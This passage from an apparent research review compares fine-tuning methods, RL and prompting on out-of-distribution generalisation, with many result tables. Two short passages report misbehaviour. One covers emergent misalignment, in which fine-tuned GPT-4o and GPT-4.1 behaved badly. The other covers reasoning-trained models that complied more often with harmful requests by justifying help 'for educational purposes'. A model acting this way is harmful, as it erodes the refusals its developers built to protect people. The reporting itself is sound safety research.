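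Some of this success may be due to easy tests. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023), Yuan, Chen and colleagues argued that the shifts in earlier work were often too mild to measure robustness. They built BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets for five tasks. Each task has one large in-distribution dataset, such as Amazon reviews for sentiment, and three out-of-distribution datasets, according to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). Five established robustness methods gave no significant improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

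Yuan and colleagues also compared fine-tuned small models with large language models. Given enough training data, the small models did much better on in-distribution examples, while large models with examples in the prompt did better on out-of-distribution ones. Both still had difficulty. This supports using large models, but the models differed in both size and how they were taught the task, so the comparison cannot establish that a large model keeps its advantage after fine-tuning.

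In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2024), Gupta and colleagues asked which OOD test sets still challenge fine-tuned models. Seegmiller and Preum cite it among works arguing that many OOD tests do not probe robustness well enough. A high score on a test set that has become easy is weak evidence that distribution shift no longer matters.

### Higher scores with similar gaps

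More recent results separate a model's OOD score from its OOD gap. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned two families of models, OPT from 2022 and the newer OLMo2, on 128 examples from one of two NLI datasets, MNLI or SNLI, then tested each model on seven other datasets. Averaging their results over those seven gives the following accuracies in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

| Model and number of weights | Fine-tuned on | ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy | OOD gap |
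|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2.7 billion | MNLI | 81.6 | 57.1 | 24.5 |
| OPT, 30 billion | MNLI | 89.0 | 63.5 | 25.5 |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | MNLI | 75.1 | 58.3 | 16.8 |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | MNLI | 61.2 | 53.9 | 7.3 |
| OLMo2, 32 billion | MNLI | 87.4 | 67.1 | 20.3 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | SNLI | 94.2 | 60.3 | 33.9 |
| OPT, 30 billion | SNLI | 96.1 | 63.9 | 32.2 |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | SNLI | 90.6 | 61.5 | 29.1 |
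| OLMo2, 13 billion | SNLI | 80.4 | 55.9 | 24.5 |
| OLMo2, 32 billion | SNLI | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.8 |

In each family, the largest model scored about 4 to 9 points higher on OOD data than the smallest. ID scores rose too, so the gap between ID and OOD scores changed by less than 4 points, and it grew in two of the four comparisons. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 trained on MNLI had the smallest gap in the table, but it had barely learned the task, so choosing a model by the size of the gap alone would favor one that performs poorly.

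These averages come from only three training runs per model, and some scores varied widely between runs. The largest models' advantage is fairly consistent across the two training sets, but the exact differences in gap are unreliable.

Newer pretraining seems to have helped models of similar size on some datasets but not others. On PAWS, which contains sentence pairs with many words in common, the 30-billion-weight OPT trained on SNLI did no better than chance, while the 32-billion-weight OLMo2 scored 69.6%. On SciTail, which is built from science questions, OPT scored 76.8% and OLMo2 only 60.7%. The two families differ in many ways besides the breadth of their pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

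### What a 73% loss means

Seegmiller and Preum report an average performance loss of 73% when user prompts shift, which sounds much worse for this view. They studied 192 pairings of training prompts with shifted test prompts, of which 64 differed in period, 56 in user group and 72 in region. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B with LoRA on 27 sets of prompts each, producing 81 models.

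The 73% is the average share of comparisons that a shifted model lost to its twin, the copy trained on prompts from the test period, group or region. It does not measure a fall in accuracy, because a model that gave good answers to every prompt, each slightly worse than its twin's, would still lose 100% of comparisons.

The loss rates behind the average also vary widely. The rate across periods was 44%, only slightly worse than the roughly 41% expected for each of two equally good models with the same number of ties. The rate across user groups was about twice as high, and across regions it was 88%.

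Across regions, the shifted models won only 1% of comparisons. Language may explain some of this, since Seegmiller and Preum's example prompts include one from Paris in French, although they had selected prompts labelled as English. Low overlap between the prompts does not explain all of it. Prompts from Tokyo and California overlapped about as much as prompts from different periods did on average (a MAUVE score of 0.54 in both cases), but the models trained on Tokyo prompts still lost 77% of comparisons on California prompts.

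Doubling the size of the model did not shrink the advantage of training on the right prompts. Against a twin trained on those prompts, the shifted 7-billion-weight Qwen model lost 44% of comparisons across periods, 88% across user groups and 88% across regions, and the 14-billion-weight model lost 45%, 89% and 88%. The larger model and its twin may well have both given better answers than the smaller pair, but the comparisons measure only the difference between twins, not whether the shifted models were better or worse than their base models.

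### Clean drawings and hand-drawn ones

In *TURTLEAI*, Wen, Staub and Singla (2026) tested a much wider range of model sizes. They asked vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to write a short Python program that reproduces a line drawing. The 102 real tasks came from a website that teaches programming to children in grades 3 to 6. For an OOD test, a person with no training in drawing copied all 102 pictures by hand on a tablet.

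Wen and colleagues made training data by using language models to generate variations on ten pictures and their programs. After five rounds they had 738,126 examples, all with clean, computer-drawn lines. They used LoRA to fine-tune two sizes of Qwen2-VL on these examples. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Model | Real tasks, before | Real tasks, after | Hand-drawn tasks, before | Hand-drawn tasks, after |
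|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 1.0 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| 72 billion weights | 11.8 | 35.3 | 7.8 | 6.9 |

Both fine-tuned models solved seven hand-drawn tasks. The larger one had solved eight before fine-tuning, but a difference of one task means little. However, a 24-point gain on the clean pictures brought no gain on the hand-drawn versions. After fine-tuning, the larger model also had the larger gap between clean and hand-drawn pictures, at 28.4 points compared with 21.6 for the smaller model.

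Wen and colleagues found a possible reason when they examined the larger model's failures on the real tasks by hand. Fine-tuning cut programming errors from 30.4% of tasks to 6.9%, while errors in understanding the picture stayed about as common. The model had become better at turning its reading of a picture into code, but not at reading the picture itself, which wobbly lines make harder. The coding improvement fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out skills the model already has.

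More clean examples did not fix the failures on hand-drawn tasks. Pixtral, a model with 12 billion weights, stopped improving on these tasks after the first round of data generation, although it kept improving on the others. The content of the training answers had a larger effect. When the answers included a description of the picture and an explanation of the code, Pixtral solved 9.8% of the hand-drawn tasks. Without them, it solved none of the hand-drawn tasks but still solved 22.5% of the real ones.

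The scoring may make the hand-drawn test look harder than it is. A program compares the model's drawing with the clean original, ignoring size, position and line width, so a model that copied the wobbles could fail. Results also varied widely among the models that Wen and colleagues prompted without fine-tuning. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in 2025, solved 36.3% of the real tasks and 28.4% of the hand-drawn ones, while GPT-5, released later that year, solved 27.5% and 1.0%.

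### A skill that small models carried to new data

If fine-tuning only selects existing abilities, a weak base model should give it little to select. *Generalization Boundaries of Fine-Tuned Small Language Models for Graph Structural Inference* (Podstawski, 2026) reports a case where small models did well on new data anyway. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links. Podstawski gave three models, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, a written list of a graph's links and asked for twelve properties of the graph, such as the number of triangles.

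He used graphs from three families. One places links at random, another tends to attach each new node to nodes that already have many links, and the third starts from a ring and rewires some links. He fine-tuned the models with LoRA on two families and tested them on the third.

Podstawski scored the estimates with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when a model ranks the graphs perfectly, and R², which is 1 when every estimate is exactly right and 0 when the estimates are no better than always giving the average. Suppose three graphs have 10, 20 and 30 triangles and a model estimates 2, 4 and 6. The Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is right. The squared errors add up to 896, and the squared distances of the true counts from their average add up to 200, so R² = 1 − 896/200 = −3.48.

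On graph families missing from the training data, the fine-tuned models' Spearman correlations were between 0.89 and 0.96, and R² was between 0.47 and 0.80. On families in the training data, both measures were above 0.96. With prompting alone, the correlations were below 0.27 and R² was negative. Either the base models had an ability that the prompt failed to bring out, or fine-tuning taught them something that carried over to other kinds of graphs. The results don't settle which explanation is right, but they show that fine-tuning can transfer to new families even in small models.

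These scores come from a format that groups each node with its neighbours. When Podstawski listed the same links one by one, R² on the family with highly connected nodes fell from 0.70–0.80 to 0.06–0.26. The ranking also weakened on graphs larger than the 20 to 30 nodes used in training. At 140 to 150 nodes, the correlation for Phi-4-mini had fallen from 0.98 to 0.75, while Qwen2.5-3B levelled off between 0.85 and 0.89. All three models are about the same size, so these differences don't measure the effect of scale.

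### Forgetting in a larger model

The case that size helps is stronger for forgetting. Wen and colleagues tested their two Qwen models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of ordinary text-only programming problems. After fine-tuning, the smaller model's score fell from 70.7% to 28.0% on HumanEval+ and from 55.3% to 33.1% on MBPP+, so it kept 40% and 60% of its original scores. The larger model's fell from 85.4% to 67.7% and from 77.5% to 73.5%, so it kept 79% and 95%.

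The two models gained similar amounts on the real drawing tasks, 24 and 27 points, so learning less does not by itself explain why the larger model forgot less. The larger model also trained for two passes over the data instead of one. Wen and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to retain general knowledge.

This comparison covers only two models from one family. Both used LoRA at the same rank, which adds proportionally fewer new weights to a larger model, and the same peak learning rate, which can greatly affect forgetting. The larger model still lost 17.7 points on HumanEval+, which would matter to anyone who also used it for ordinary programming.

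### Having seen the test already

Broad pretraining gives a model experience with tweets in general. It may also have included the very tweets in the firm's test set, perhaps with their labels. Suppose a model has memorised a fifth of the test tweets and classifies 70% of the others correctly. It scores

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 70 = 76%

but on new tweets it will still score 70%. Larger models could gain more from this if they memorise more, and the gain would look like robustness.

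Boglioni and colleagues looked for signs that OPT and OLMo2 had been pretrained on the NLI test sets. Most of their checks were inconclusive, though they found no sign that the models had memorised the sets outright. Seegmiller and Preum cite a result from Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) that is consistent with models depending on familiar text. Reading comprehension fell by up to 70% as natural changes made passages less like the versions in the pretraining data. This evidence is indirect, since the changes may also have made the passages harder.

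### Fine-tuning at the frontier

None of these experiments fine-tuned a current frontier model. Boglioni and colleagues stopped at 32 billion weights for lack of computing power. Fine-tuning the 72-billion-weight drawing model took about 224 hours on eight H100 processors, compared with 15 hours for the small one. Outside researchers can fine-tune a model with private weights only if its developer offers a service for it, and the developer controls which settings they can change. Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5 and o3 with prompts, without fine-tuning them.

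The closest evidence comes from the emergent misalignment experiments, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI. Both models had far broader pretraining than BERT, yet both learned to behave badly when a prompt resembled the harmful part of their training data. Their broader pretraining did not lead them to learn the rule the developer wanted. It may even have increased the number of rules they could learn, since a model must be able to recognise the style of a coding request before it can tie its behaviour to that style.

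A better base model could solve the hotel firm's problem by making fine-tuning unnecessary. If the new model classifies 95% of tweets correctly from an instruction, the firm can use it as it is. If the firm still wants to fine-tune, perhaps to run a smaller and cheaper model or to apply its own definition of a complaint, it should test the fine-tuned copy on tweets again, because the copy may not match the base model's 95%.

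## Does reinforcement learning generalise better than supervised fine-tuning?

The hotel firm trained its classifier with SFT. It could use the same labels for RL fine-tuning, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 for any other. Many researchers believe that RL fine-tuning generalises better to new data than SFT does. Chu and colleagues summarised this belief in the title of a 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*.

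### The evidence behind the slogan

Chu and colleagues trained models on a card game and a navigation task, then tested them with changed rules or pictures. In the card game, General Points, the model has to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. The SFT models did well under the training rules but often failed under the new ones, while RL improved scores under both. The RL models had already been through some SFT, so the comparison was between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL.

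In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card-game test before disputing what it means. In their training data, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. After SFT on 10,000 solved hands without written reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B solved 71% of new hands under that rule. It solved none when all three cards counted as 5, 7 or 12, or when they counted as 11, 12 and 13 respectively. With RL, the same model solved 92% under the training rule and between 72% and 87% under the new ones.

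Two other papers extended the claim beyond games. According to Lin and colleagues, Huan and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on mathematics with RL also improved on other subjects, including tasks that need little reasoning, whereas models trained with SFT often got worse at those tasks. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that SFT makes a model forget more of its earlier abilities than RL does, and linked this to how far training had moved the model from the base model.

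### Why RL tends to stay near the base model

RL can reinforce only answers that the model already gives some of the time. Suppose a base model solves a sum correctly in a short style 60% of the time and in a formal style 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 30%. A program that checks only the result rewards both styles equally. If RL removed the wrong answers and kept the two styles in their old proportions, the model would use the short style 86% of the time. If a developer had only textbook solutions in the formal style, SFT would push the model towards using that style every time.

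The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones:

Σᵢ p_new(i) · ln [ p_new(i) / p_base(i) ]

Both models now get every sum right, but the divergence is ln(1/0.7) = 0.36 for the RL model and ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 for the SFT model. Real RL tends to favour whichever successful behaviour was more common at the start, as Barzdukas and colleagues showed for RL selecting among conditional policies. But even a model that used only the short style would have a divergence of 0.51.

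The size of the training steps could also explain why RL models stay close to the original model. Lin and colleagues used a learning rate for RL that was one-tenth of their rate for SFT. Joshi and colleagues found settings that let SFT match the gain from RL with almost no forgetting.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether staying close to the base model helps, by adding penalties to SFT for moving away from the base model's weights or its probabilities. The penalties helped with changed instructions, but less than varying the wording of the training prompts did, and they could slightly lower ID scores and scores on harder problems. Staying close to the base model therefore seems to protect some abilities but not to explain the whole difference between SFT and reinforcement learning.

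### The weight hidden in the SFT gradient

A second explanation concerns how strongly each method reacts to an improbable answer. For a question x with target answer y*, SFT moves the weights along ∇ log p(y* | x). RL moves them along an average over the model's own answers,

E[ r(y) · ∇ log p(y | x) ]

where r(y) is the reward. Let the reward be 1 for an exact copy of the target and 0 for anything else, and divide each term by p(y | x). Only the target contributes to the average, and it appears with probability p(y* | x), so

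p(y* | x) · [1 / p(y* | x)] · ∇ log p(y* | x) = ∇ log p(y* | x)

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has the same gradient as reinforcement learning (RL) with a reward for copying the target exactly and an extra weight of one divided by the target's probability under the model. A target with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 100, and one with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 2. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derive this result in *On the Generalization of SFT* and argue that the large weights make training unstable and cause the model to overfit to a few rare examples.

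The figure of 100 can mislead, because RL would sample that target only once in a hundred attempts. For a one-word answer, SFT pushes up the target word's score, before the network turns scores into probabilities, with a strength of 1 − p, while RL pushes it up with an average strength of p(1 − p).

| Probability of the target | Extra weight in SFT | SFT's push | RL's average push |
|---|---|---|---|
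| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

SFT pushes the model about twice as hard toward the improbable target as toward the likely one. The difference is larger in RL, which barely reacts to an answer the model almost never gives. SFT can therefore teach a model something it would not have tried, but it also pushes the model hard toward every odd phrase in the training answers.

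Wu and colleagues propose dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies each word-piece's loss by the probability the model currently gives it. Training treats this multiplier as a fixed number at each step, so the multiplier cancels the extra weight. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and tested them on five sets of problems. The table gives average accuracy over the five sets, in per cent.

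| Model | Base | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

On some of the harder benchmarks, SFT lowered the score and DFT raised it. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.88% on Olympiad problems before fine-tuning, 12.63% after SFT and 27.08% after DFT.

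All five test sets are mathematics, so these results don't show whether DFT helps on other subjects. The training solutions came from NuminaMath, a collection of uneven quality. DFT gives little weight to words to which the model assigns a low probability, which would help if many of those words came from poor solutions. It could do harm when the developer wants the model to learn an unlikely word, such as an arbitrary code for a type of complaint.

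The hotel firm's model answers with a single word, so RL and DFT are nearly the same method in this case. The average reward for a review is p, the probability of its correct label, and the gradient of p is p · ∇ log p, which is the DFT update. If the length shortcut gives the correct label for every training review, neither method would remove it, because a model that uses it gets full reward.

### Renamed commands in a box-pushing game

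Lin and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in the tests that seemed to show SFT memorising. Besides the card game, they used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 3,981 positions from small puzzles with one box, each labelled with a good move. Every prompt named the moves "Up", "Down", "Left" and "Right".

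Qwen then solved 98% of new puzzles of the same kind. When the prompt gave the moves new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down, it solved none. To test whether it could still play, the researchers kept the instruction to answer with numbers but had the scoring program accept only the old words. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles because it ignored the instruction and kept answering "Up" and "Left". It could still play the game, but it no longer used the part of the prompt that had stayed the same throughout training.

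The training data fit both "use the names in the prompt" and "use these four words", as with the ambiguous datasets described earlier. Lin and colleagues removed the ambiguity by picking four new random words to name the moves in each training example. They also trained on chains of thought (CoT). The table gives the percentage of puzzles that Qwen solved. The last two columns are averages, one over three sets of new names and the other over three kinds of harder puzzle: larger grids, a second box, or both.

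| Training | Same kind of puzzle | New names | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 39 |
| SFT, answers only, varied names | 91 | 88 | 32 |
| SFT with CoT | 100 | 58 | 46 |
| SFT with CoT, varied names | 100 | 98 | 57 |
| RL | 90 | 67 | 27 |

Varying the names almost solved the naming problem but did nothing for harder puzzles, which improved with written reasoning.

In the card game, reasoning mattered more than varied prompts. SFT with CoT took Qwen to 90% when the face cards counted as 5 or 7, even with fixed rules in the training prompts, compared with 80% and 87% for RL. Answer-only SFT with varied rules reached about 70%, but fell below 10% when the cards had values absent from training. Ignoring the rules does not explain all of Qwen's failures in this game either, since the answer-only model solved only 1% of hands in the fake version.

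These results show that SFT can generalise well on both games, but they are weaker evidence that it generalises as well as RL. The chains of thought used for SFT came from Qwen3-8B, a newer model than either of the two tested, after Lin and colleagues had trained it with RL on each game. SFT therefore trained the models to copy reasoning that another model had already learned through RL.

The RL runs were also a weak baseline. In Sokoban, the reward depended on choosing the same move as the stored solution, so a different but equally good move scored almost nothing. Llama reached only 43% on ordinary puzzles with RL, compared with 99% with SFT and CoT. Lin and colleagues report no separate RL run with varied names. They also chose which version of each model to report by its average score on the tests themselves, which can hide a collapse later in training. RL still did better on one test,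 the card game with five cards instead of four, where Llama reached 37% with RL and 23% with the best SFT recipe.

### A fall in scores before the gain

Huan and colleagues tested how mathematics training affects performance in other subjects, and later researchers asked whether that training had stopped too soon. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* describes training Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions written by Qwen3-32B, a larger model. The researchers kept only solutions with a correct final answer. After one pass over the data, they saw much the same pattern as Huan and colleagues, with large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. They then continued for eight passes and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

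The table follows LiveCodeBench (programming problems), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and IFEval (following instructions). Scores are averages in per cent over the three runs.

| Point in training | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Average length of a GPQA answer, in word-pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| A quarter of one pass | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
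| One pass | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| Eight passes | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

In the main run, the model's score rose to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench and 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond. (The main results list the base model's GPQA score as 44.1%, but the appendix lists it as 41.8%.) Testing after a quarter of a pass through the training data would have shown severe damage, and testing after one pass would have shown a loss on IFEval that later disappeared.

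The answer lengths suggest that, during the fall, the model has learned to write at length but not yet to reach a conclusion. On one geometry problem, an early version repeatedly wrote that its approach had failed, never tried a simpler one, and reached the 32,768-token limit before giving an answer. Answers averaged 23,300 tokens, so many others were probably cut off too. Part of the fall may therefore reflect unfinished answers rather than lost knowledge.

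Longer answers may also explain part of the final gain. The trained model wrote about nine times as much per science question as the base model. When the researchers cut the exploratory reasoning from the same training solutions and kept only the final explanations, the GPQA score rose to just 48.3% and the LiveCodeBench score to 40.3%. The model seems to have learned to try, check and revise in mathematics and then done the same in science.

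The choice of training solutions could reverse the result. The researchers trained the same base model on four sets of about 20,000 examples each. Three used the same mathematics problems, and the fourth used Countdown, a game where players use arithmetic to reach a target number. Scores are in per cent.

| Training solutions | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
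| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long solutions | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Final explanations only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long solutions | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

NuminaMath's solutions are often short, and some skip steps. Results from that dataset alone would suggest that SFT makes a model worse at everything. But training on long solutions to Countdown helped with school competition problems and code, even though Countdown contains no algebra, geometry or programming. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT only makes a model memorise its training examples.

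Weaker base models gained less. Trained on the long mathematics solutions, Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 39.7% to 48.5% on GPQA but only from 29.1% to 31.0% on LiveCodeBench. The version with 1.7 billion weights gained little or got worse on every test. It also kept writing very long answers, which suggests it had copied the style of the reasoning without learning to reason that way. Not every model recovered fully. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B rose from 7.8% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 42.3% and had not recovered after eight passes.

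Training on long solutions also made models less safe. The researchers gave three models 300 harmful requests, and the models complied substantially more often after this training. Training on only the final explanations, with the same questions and answers, reduced safety much less. The base models had often refused briefly, whereas the trained models tended to begin with a warning, justify answering with phrases such as "for educational purposes", and then help. A program that searched for such phrases flagged 6.3% of Qwen3-14B's responses before training, 31.0% after training on final explanations and 67.3% after training on long solutions. These percentages are rough because the program works by matching words. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way past obstacles and treated its own refusal as an obstacle.

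The paper also compares SFT directly with RL, using the same base model, questions and number of weight updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and the results on general abilities were mixed. But SFT trained on a larger model's solutions, while RL had only the questions, and the two methods used different amounts of total computation. The paper does not conclude that SFT is better in general.

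### Giving SFT as much data as RL

RL also generates far more answers than a typical SFT dataset contains. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on 17,391 mathematics problems and sampled eight answers to each. They then trained other copies with SFT on datasets of different sizes, using answers from either Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or the RL-trained copy. The scores below are averages over twelve tests outside mathematics, including science, planning, and reasoning in Chinese and Indonesian.

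| Training | Number of answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 33.8 |
| RL | 8 per question | 43.8 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's answers | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, RL-trained copy's answers | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's answers | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT, RL-trained copy's answers | 138,264 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% RL-trained copy's, 10% Qwen3-14B's | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

SFT did much worse than RL when it was trained on one correct answer per question. When it was trained on as many answers as RL had used, it matched RL if most of them came from the RL-trained copy of the model. Hou and colleagues conclude that the best mixture of answers beat RL, but its lead is 0.6 points, about one standard error of the difference. That standard error accounts only for the choice of test questions, and they did not repeat the training with other random seeds. With Qwen3-8B-Base as the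 starting model, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. Both results can fairly be read as showing that the best mixture was as good as RL.

The source of the answers mattered at least as much as their number. On Qwen2.5-7B, SFT on 138,264 answers from the stronger model scored seven points below RL, while SFT on only 14,512 answers from the RL-trained copy scored higher than SFT on the larger set. A developer would have to run RL first to match it this way, but the experiment shows that SFT can pass on nearly all of what RL achieved, so the SFT loss by itself does not prevent a model from generalising.

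Much of the original gap came from two of the twelve tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+. After SFT on the smaller set of Qwen3-14B's answers, the model scored 1.1% and 0.8% on them. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10%, and scores near 1% probably mean that the scoring program could not find an answer in the required format. Such errors are still a problem for users, but they don't necessarily show that the model failed to reason. Over the other ten tests, the base model averages 37.5, the RL model 44.7, the model trained by SFT on the small set of the RL-trained copy's answers 43.2, and the one trained on the small set of Qwen3-14B's answers 41.7. The gap between RL and the weakest SFT model shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0.

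The large datasets also contained wrong answers. Hou and colleagues first matched the 39,623 correct answers that RL had produced, which brought SFT close to RL on the general tests. Adding 98,641 answers with wrong results raised the scores further, even though SFT teaches a model to imitate whatever it trains on. The researchers suggest that many of the wrong answers contain correct intermediate steps.

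RL uses wrong answers differently. The algorithm in these experiments, called GRPO, gives each answer a weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

over the group of answers to the same question. If two of eight answers are right, each right one has a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, or all are wrong, none stands out and the question has no effect. RL therefore skips questions that are far too easy or far too hard for the model. Some researchers whom Hou and colleagues cite attribute part of RL's advantage to this filtering. In line with that idea, SFT did better on the general tests when Hou and colleagues kept only the roughly 10,000 questions that the model had solved at least once during RL.

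Hou and colleagues also trained for several passes on fewer answers, with about the same computation, to separate the effects of more data and more training. The scores on general reasoning were lower. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports an apparently opposite result. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 59.9% on GPQA after eight passes over 2,560 long solutions, but only 46.8% after one pass over all 20,480. The sources of the solutions may explain the difference. Long solutions from a larger model are unfamiliar and take several passes to learn, whereas answers from an RL-trained copy of the same model are already close to what the model being trained would write, so repeating them adds little. Nobody has tested this explanation by swapping the two kinds of data.

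Hou and colleagues think that larger datasets help because they include more of the rare solution methods. They used a language model to sort the answers into 138 methods, such as symmetry or proof by contradiction. When they removed the rarest methods from the training data, the fine-tuned model used such methods 431 times on MMLU-Pro+ instead of 589, and reached a correct answer with them 21 times instead of 84.

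They support this with a theorem about a one-layer network in which each question has K correct methods. RL learns all K equally. For SFT, generalisation is guaranteed only for methods that make up at least 1/ln K of the training answers, and SFT fails on at least half of the new cases that need a method with a share below 1/K. For K = 100, the first threshold is 22%, which at most four methods can reach at once, so the theorem cannot explain how SFT would learn dozens of rare methods. The RL result also depends on the network starting with equal attention to all K methods. A pretrained model is already more likely to use some methods than others, and RL may strengthen that bias.

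### Learning a new skill and keeping an old one

"Generalises better" can mean that a newly learned skill works on new data, or that training leaves other skills intact. A firm that teaches a model mathematics might want both, but the method that does better on one could do worse on the other.

| Study | Main test | What it mostly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | New rules and pictures in the trained games | Whether a new skill transfers |
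| Huan and colleagues | Other subjects after mathematics training | Both, depending on the subject |
| *RL's Razor* | Earlier abilities after training on a new task | Whether old skills survive |
| Wu and colleagues | Harder mathematics | Whether a new skill transfers |
| Lin and colleagues | Renamed moves and harder puzzles | Both, depending on the test |
| *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* | Code and science; refusals | Transfer for code and science, survival for refusals |
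| Hou and colleagues | Twelve tests outside mathematics | Both, mixed with answer format |

Even the test behind the slogan mixes learning a new skill with keeping an old one. The models had to learn to play Sokoban, but they could already follow the prompt. When Lin and colleagues examined answers throughout training, they found that the models used the new names for moves correctly at first but lost this ability as SFT with a fixed prompt went on. Varying the names preserved the ability, and written reasoning improved the models' play.

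Comparing a model's overall score before and after training cannot separate gains from losses. Suppose a base model answers 60 of 100 science questions correctly, and so does its fine-tuned copy. Training may have changed nothing, or the copy may now get 15 more questions right and 15 others wrong. Researchers can report gains and losses separately if they keep the individual answers, though they need several samples per question to tell a real change from chance.

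The evidence that RL preserves old skills better than SFT is stronger than the evidence that it teaches new skills that transfer further. The results on forgetting are consistent with RL training on the model's own answers, although careful SFT can come close. On new skills, SFT matched or beat RL in all three replies when it used varied prompts, long solutions or more data. The largest model in these replies has 27 billion weights, and the largest compared directly with RL has 14 billion, so the results could differ for the much larger models that companies now sell.

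### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would use each method to train copies of the same base model, on the same questions with the same variety of wording. Researchers would choose the learning rate separately for each method, using only in-distribution scores. They would compare copies with equal gains on the trained task, set the same limit on answer length, and accept correct answers in any format. They would also repeat the training with several random seeds, and count the resources used to produce the training answers as well as those used to learn from them.

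The training answers are the hardest thing to hold fixed in this comparison, because an RL model keeps generating new ones as it changes. Researchers could separate the possible causes by training three copies of the same model. They would train the first with RL and save every answer it samples. They would train the second with SFT on the correct answers from that set, and the third with SFT on the same number of correct answers to the same questions from another model. If the second copy generalises as well as the first, RL's advantage comes from the answers it produces, which a developer can store and reuse. If the second does worse, RL gains something from penalising wrong answers or from training on answers sampled from the current version of the model. Any gap between the second and third copies would measure the effect of which model wrote the answers.

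Researchers could add a fourth copy that trains with SFT on correct answers freshly sampled from its current version. This would be almost the same as RL, because raising the log probability of those answers follows the RL gradient for a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones.

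## Does few-shot prompting still win when models and examples are matched?

Comparisons of prompting with fine-tuning, like those of SFT with RL, have often varied more than the method. The belief that few-shot prompting holds up better on out-of-distribution (OOD) data comes largely from work in 2022 and 2023, in which researchers fine-tuned small models and prompted very large ones.

### Small fine-tuned models against large prompted ones

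The belief that few-shot prompting handles unfamiliar data better than fine-tuning comes from two papers, according to Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. Si and colleagues compared prompted GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, with fine-tuned models such as RoBERTa-large, which has about one five-hundredth as many. They fine-tuned on the full training set but gave GPT-3 only a few examples. Awadalla and colleagues found prompting more robust on question answering and argued that size did little for the robustness of fine-tuned models, but the largest model they fine-tuned had 1.5 billion weights.

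In the first paper, GPT-3 scored 77.6% on MNLI and 75.3% on HANS, the test set built to expose the word-overlap shortcut, when its prompt contained examples from MNLI. With examples from QQP, a collection of question pairs that may or may not have the same meaning, it scored 83.5% on QQP and 73.7% on PAWS-QQP, a harder set of pairs with many words in common. The PAWS-QQP score is only 1.9 points above the 71.8% that a model would get by always giving the more common answer.

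Some later comparisons used models of similar size but fine-tuned them too little. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, cite papers that found prompting better after fine-tuning for one to five passes over the data. With a few dozen examples, that is a handful of training steps. They also cite papers that found fine-tuning better after giving the two methods different models or different numbers of examples.

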